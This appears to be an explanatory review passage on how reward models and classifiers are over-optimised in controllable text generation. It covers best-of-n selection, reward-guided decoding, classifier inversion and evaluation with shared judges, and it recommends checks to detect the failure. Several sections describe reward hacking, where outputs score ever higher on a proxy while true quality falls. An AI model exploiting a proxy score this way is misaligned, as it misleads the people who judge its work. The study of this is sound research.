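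Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They express each draft's score as a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the true quality of drafts at that percentile, the best-scoring of $n$ drafts has an average quality of

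$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that $f$ changes direction at most once, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem allows a good enough scorer to improve the output at any $n$, although they call over-optimisation inevitable.

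They also tested this on 60,000 answers by a small language model to a single prompt, after reversing the order of quality among the highest-scoring answers. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, always taking the highest-scoring of about 50 or more drafts gave a worse result than a gentler rule, which picks draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the gentler rule raised true quality by about 10%.

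A more realistic experiment used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's from the start, and it was best not to select among drafts at all. The runs that Khalaf and colleagues highlight had 25% noise in the preference labels, so wrong labels contributed to the failure.

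#### More drafts as stronger guidance

Drawing more drafts looks like a harmless way to spend extra computation, but it also increases the guidance strength. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, show that keeping the best of $n$ drafts is roughly equivalent to guidance with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2\ln n}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the spread of the scores. (This is the leading term, and it assumes bell-shaped scores.) Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 therefore makes the guidance about 1.7 times as strong.

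Faria and Smith's own method keeps the guidance strength fixed. It starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It always accepts a new version that scores sufficiently better and sometimes accepts a worse one. With more rounds, the results come closer to a fixed target distribution. In their tests, keeping the highest-scoring draft eventually gave worse answers as computation increased, while their method did not. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also reports that accuracy rises and then falls as the number of drafts grows.

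Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, evaluate the method by how often its answer wins a comparison with another answer, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. They prove that keeping the best draft is optimal by this measure under mild conditions, provided that the number of drafts is tuned. This result is compatible with the failures that the other studies observed when the number grew too large.

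### Pushing a reward too far

The same thing happens when a reward model guides each token. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* measured this in Qwen3-8B using one such method, ARGS, at four strengths from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the guided answers with unguided ones.

At a strength of 0.5, guidance did no harm. At higher strengths, the average reward went up, but GPT-4 found fewer than 40% of the guided answers at least as good as the unguided ones. Limiting the reward for any one token to 2 prevented the failure at every strength tested, and a limit of 5 reduced it. Both limits lowered the average reward, so choosing a version by reward alone would have meant choosing the one without a limit, which performed worst.

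The study distinguishes this from *over-steering*, in which the text becomes incoherent and the reward also drops. The drop in reward makes over-steering easier to notice.

Weak guidance is safer, but it may leave too much of the base model's behaviour in place. In an example from the same study, a model answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. If a user's rewards for the slanted and neutral answers are 1 and 2, the model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time under guidance at a strength of 1. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 lowers this to 31%. Developers thus have a good reason to exaggerate a reward, even though exaggeration causes over-optimisation.

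### A code that satisfies only the classifier

Dathathri and colleagues gave PPLM safeguards that keep its output close to what GPT-2 would write. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested a different kind of system, a concept-bottleneck model, without any such safeguard.

During training, an encoder turns a restaurant review into a code, a list of numbers with separate parts for sentiment, type of cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. Small classifiers learn to predict each attribute from its part of the code, while a language model learns to reproduce the review from the whole code. When a user requests a new review, there is no text to encode, so the program has to get a code another way.

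The obvious solution is to search for a code that the classifiers like. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion. For the requested attributes $c_a$, it looks for

$$z^\star=\arg\min_z\sum_a -\log p(c_a\mid z_a)$$

The search finds codes that the classifiers label with the requested attributes. But the text generated from those codes has the attributes only about as often as chance would predict, a problem that did not show up in training. Accuracy on four models was between 41.5% and 46.9%, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. One output began "class class class Class Class Class Kids", and others were readable but had nothing to do with restaurants.

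Bing and Shao traced the failure to the inverted codes. Nothing in the formula keeps $z$ close to the codes of real reviews, and the inverted codes were three to seven times as far from real codes as the codes that worked were. The language model had never learned to handle such distant codes. In the Llama model, they disturbed the activations about 40 times as much as the code of a real review did.

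The researchers then tried two remedies on the same trained models:

| Where the code comes from | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion with a penalty for unusual codes | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Predicted average code for the requested attributes | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The penalty helps by keeping the search near real codes, which supports the diagnosis. The last method replaces the search with a small network that predicts the average code of reviews with the requested attributes. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual reviews.

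Bing and Shao's result applies only to concept-bottleneck models, so it does not show that PPLM or GeDi fails in this way. But it shows that a high classifier score on a model's internal state is weak evidence of what text the model will generate.

### Which families can over-optimise

A conditional language model with ordinary training imitates real texts that carried the requested code, and real texts seldom consist of one repeated word. It has no mechanism that searches for high scores. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests on new combinations of attributes, GPT-2 Medium with control codes scored 68.3%, while Bing and Shao's repaired method scored 61.5% with the same base model.

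The risk returns when someone strengthens the code beyond its ordinary effect, as Fan and colleagues did with their topic tags. It can also arise in training. DisCup tunes its soft prompt using a classifier's feedback, and Hu and Li's causal model is trained with a reward from one, so errors in those classifiers can affect the generated text.

Prompting doesn't start a search either, but the prompted model has usually been through preference training, which is a form of optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in this training, with scores that keep rising after quality has started to fall. The pattern also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which trains no separate reward model, when training moves the model far from its starting point. The developer decides how far to train the model, and a user can't undo that training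 by rewording a request.

### When the judge shares the guide's mistakes

Both failures can go unnoticed if the classifier that evaluates the output learned from the same data as the one that guided it. Suppose both learned from the forum to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. Both then classify a fluent insult as harmless, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The problem is worse for over-optimised text, because the search favours text that the guiding classifier gets wrong, and the evaluating classifier is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

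Splitting one dataset between guide and judge doesn't solve this. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes a topic judge trained on the part of AG News that the generator had not used. This judge could still learn the same accidental clues from similar articles. For toxicity, the researchers found that the original paper and its published code named different classifiers as the judge. They tried both and kept the one whose scores came closer to the published results.

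#### Measuring the advantage

The effect is visible in *Mix and Match*, a method that repeatedly edits a sentence and tends to accept changes that score higher under a sentiment classifier and the language model BERT. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) scored its output with both the guiding classifier and an outside one. They did the same for text from PPLM, which had used neither classifier.

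| Length in tokens | Mix and Match: guiding classifier | Mix and Match: outside classifier | PPLM: same guiding classifier | PPLM: same outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

The outside classifier gave both methods lower scores, so part of the drop comes from its stricter scoring. But Mix and Match lost 25 to 30 points, while PPLM lost only 13 to 17. The difference, 12 to 16 points, is a rough estimate of what Mix and Match gained from being scored by the same classifier that guided it. The true gain could be larger, because the outside classifier was also a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews.

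Fluency scores have the same weakness. PPLM, which generates text with GPT-2, scored better on GPT-2's perplexity, while Mix and Match scored better on a BERT-based measure. Human judges preferred Mix and Match for the two shorter text lengths and narrowly preferred PPLM for the longest.

#### Two judges of the same broken text

Bing and Shao also tried classifier inversion on sentiment alone, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy was 91.6% according to one judge and 50.0% according to another, which is no better than chance. The text had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text generated from the codes of real reviews.

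They attribute the high score to a judge that answers "positive" when text is garbled. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge answered "negative" for 83% of the texts meant to be negative. Some negative words may have survived in the garbled output. A test on product reviews shows the problem they describe more clearly. Inversion scored 99.4% on sentiment when every request was for a positive review, but 72.8% when the requests were mixed.

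### Checks that expose the failures

The most direct check for over-optimisation is to raise the guidance strength in steps and score the outputs at each step with a separate judge that was not used for guidance. If the guide's score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the guidance is too strong. Khalaf and colleagues use this check to choose the number of drafts or the value of λ, which requires collecting trusted scores for a sample of outputs only once.

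An independent classifier for evaluating a method must be trained on different data from the method, and suitable data may not exist. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) used a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews to test a method trained on another collection of film reviews. The results were similar to those from a classifier trained on the method's own collection, so shared data doesn't always distort a result. However, this is little evidence about subjects other than film. The researchers had no second topic dataset with the same categories.

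Another check doesn't depend on the attribute. A classifier that could tell three training collections apart with 99.3% accuracy tested whether the output resembled the collection the method had learned from. This check can detect talk about films or news style even when the sentiment or topic is correct.

Hu and Li went further by changing the judge's training data. They trained their method on deliberately skewed reviews, but trained the judge on a large sample without the skew. A judge trained on the skewed reviews might have counted the bias as good control.

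Automatic measures of quality are most useful in combination. In Bing and Shao's tests, the broken text from inversion had the highest diversity score, 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for text generated with a strong penalty, because random words rarely repeat in the same order. Perplexity detected that failure, but it can miss repetition, which diversity scores detect.

To detect distribution shift, people have to label text from the prompts that users will send and report the results separately for each kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an F1 of 0.53 on one set of prompts and 0.14 on the other, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Human labels are also the best check on a standard judge such as Perspective, since Welbl and colleagues' raters found that many of its high scores after detoxification were false alarms.
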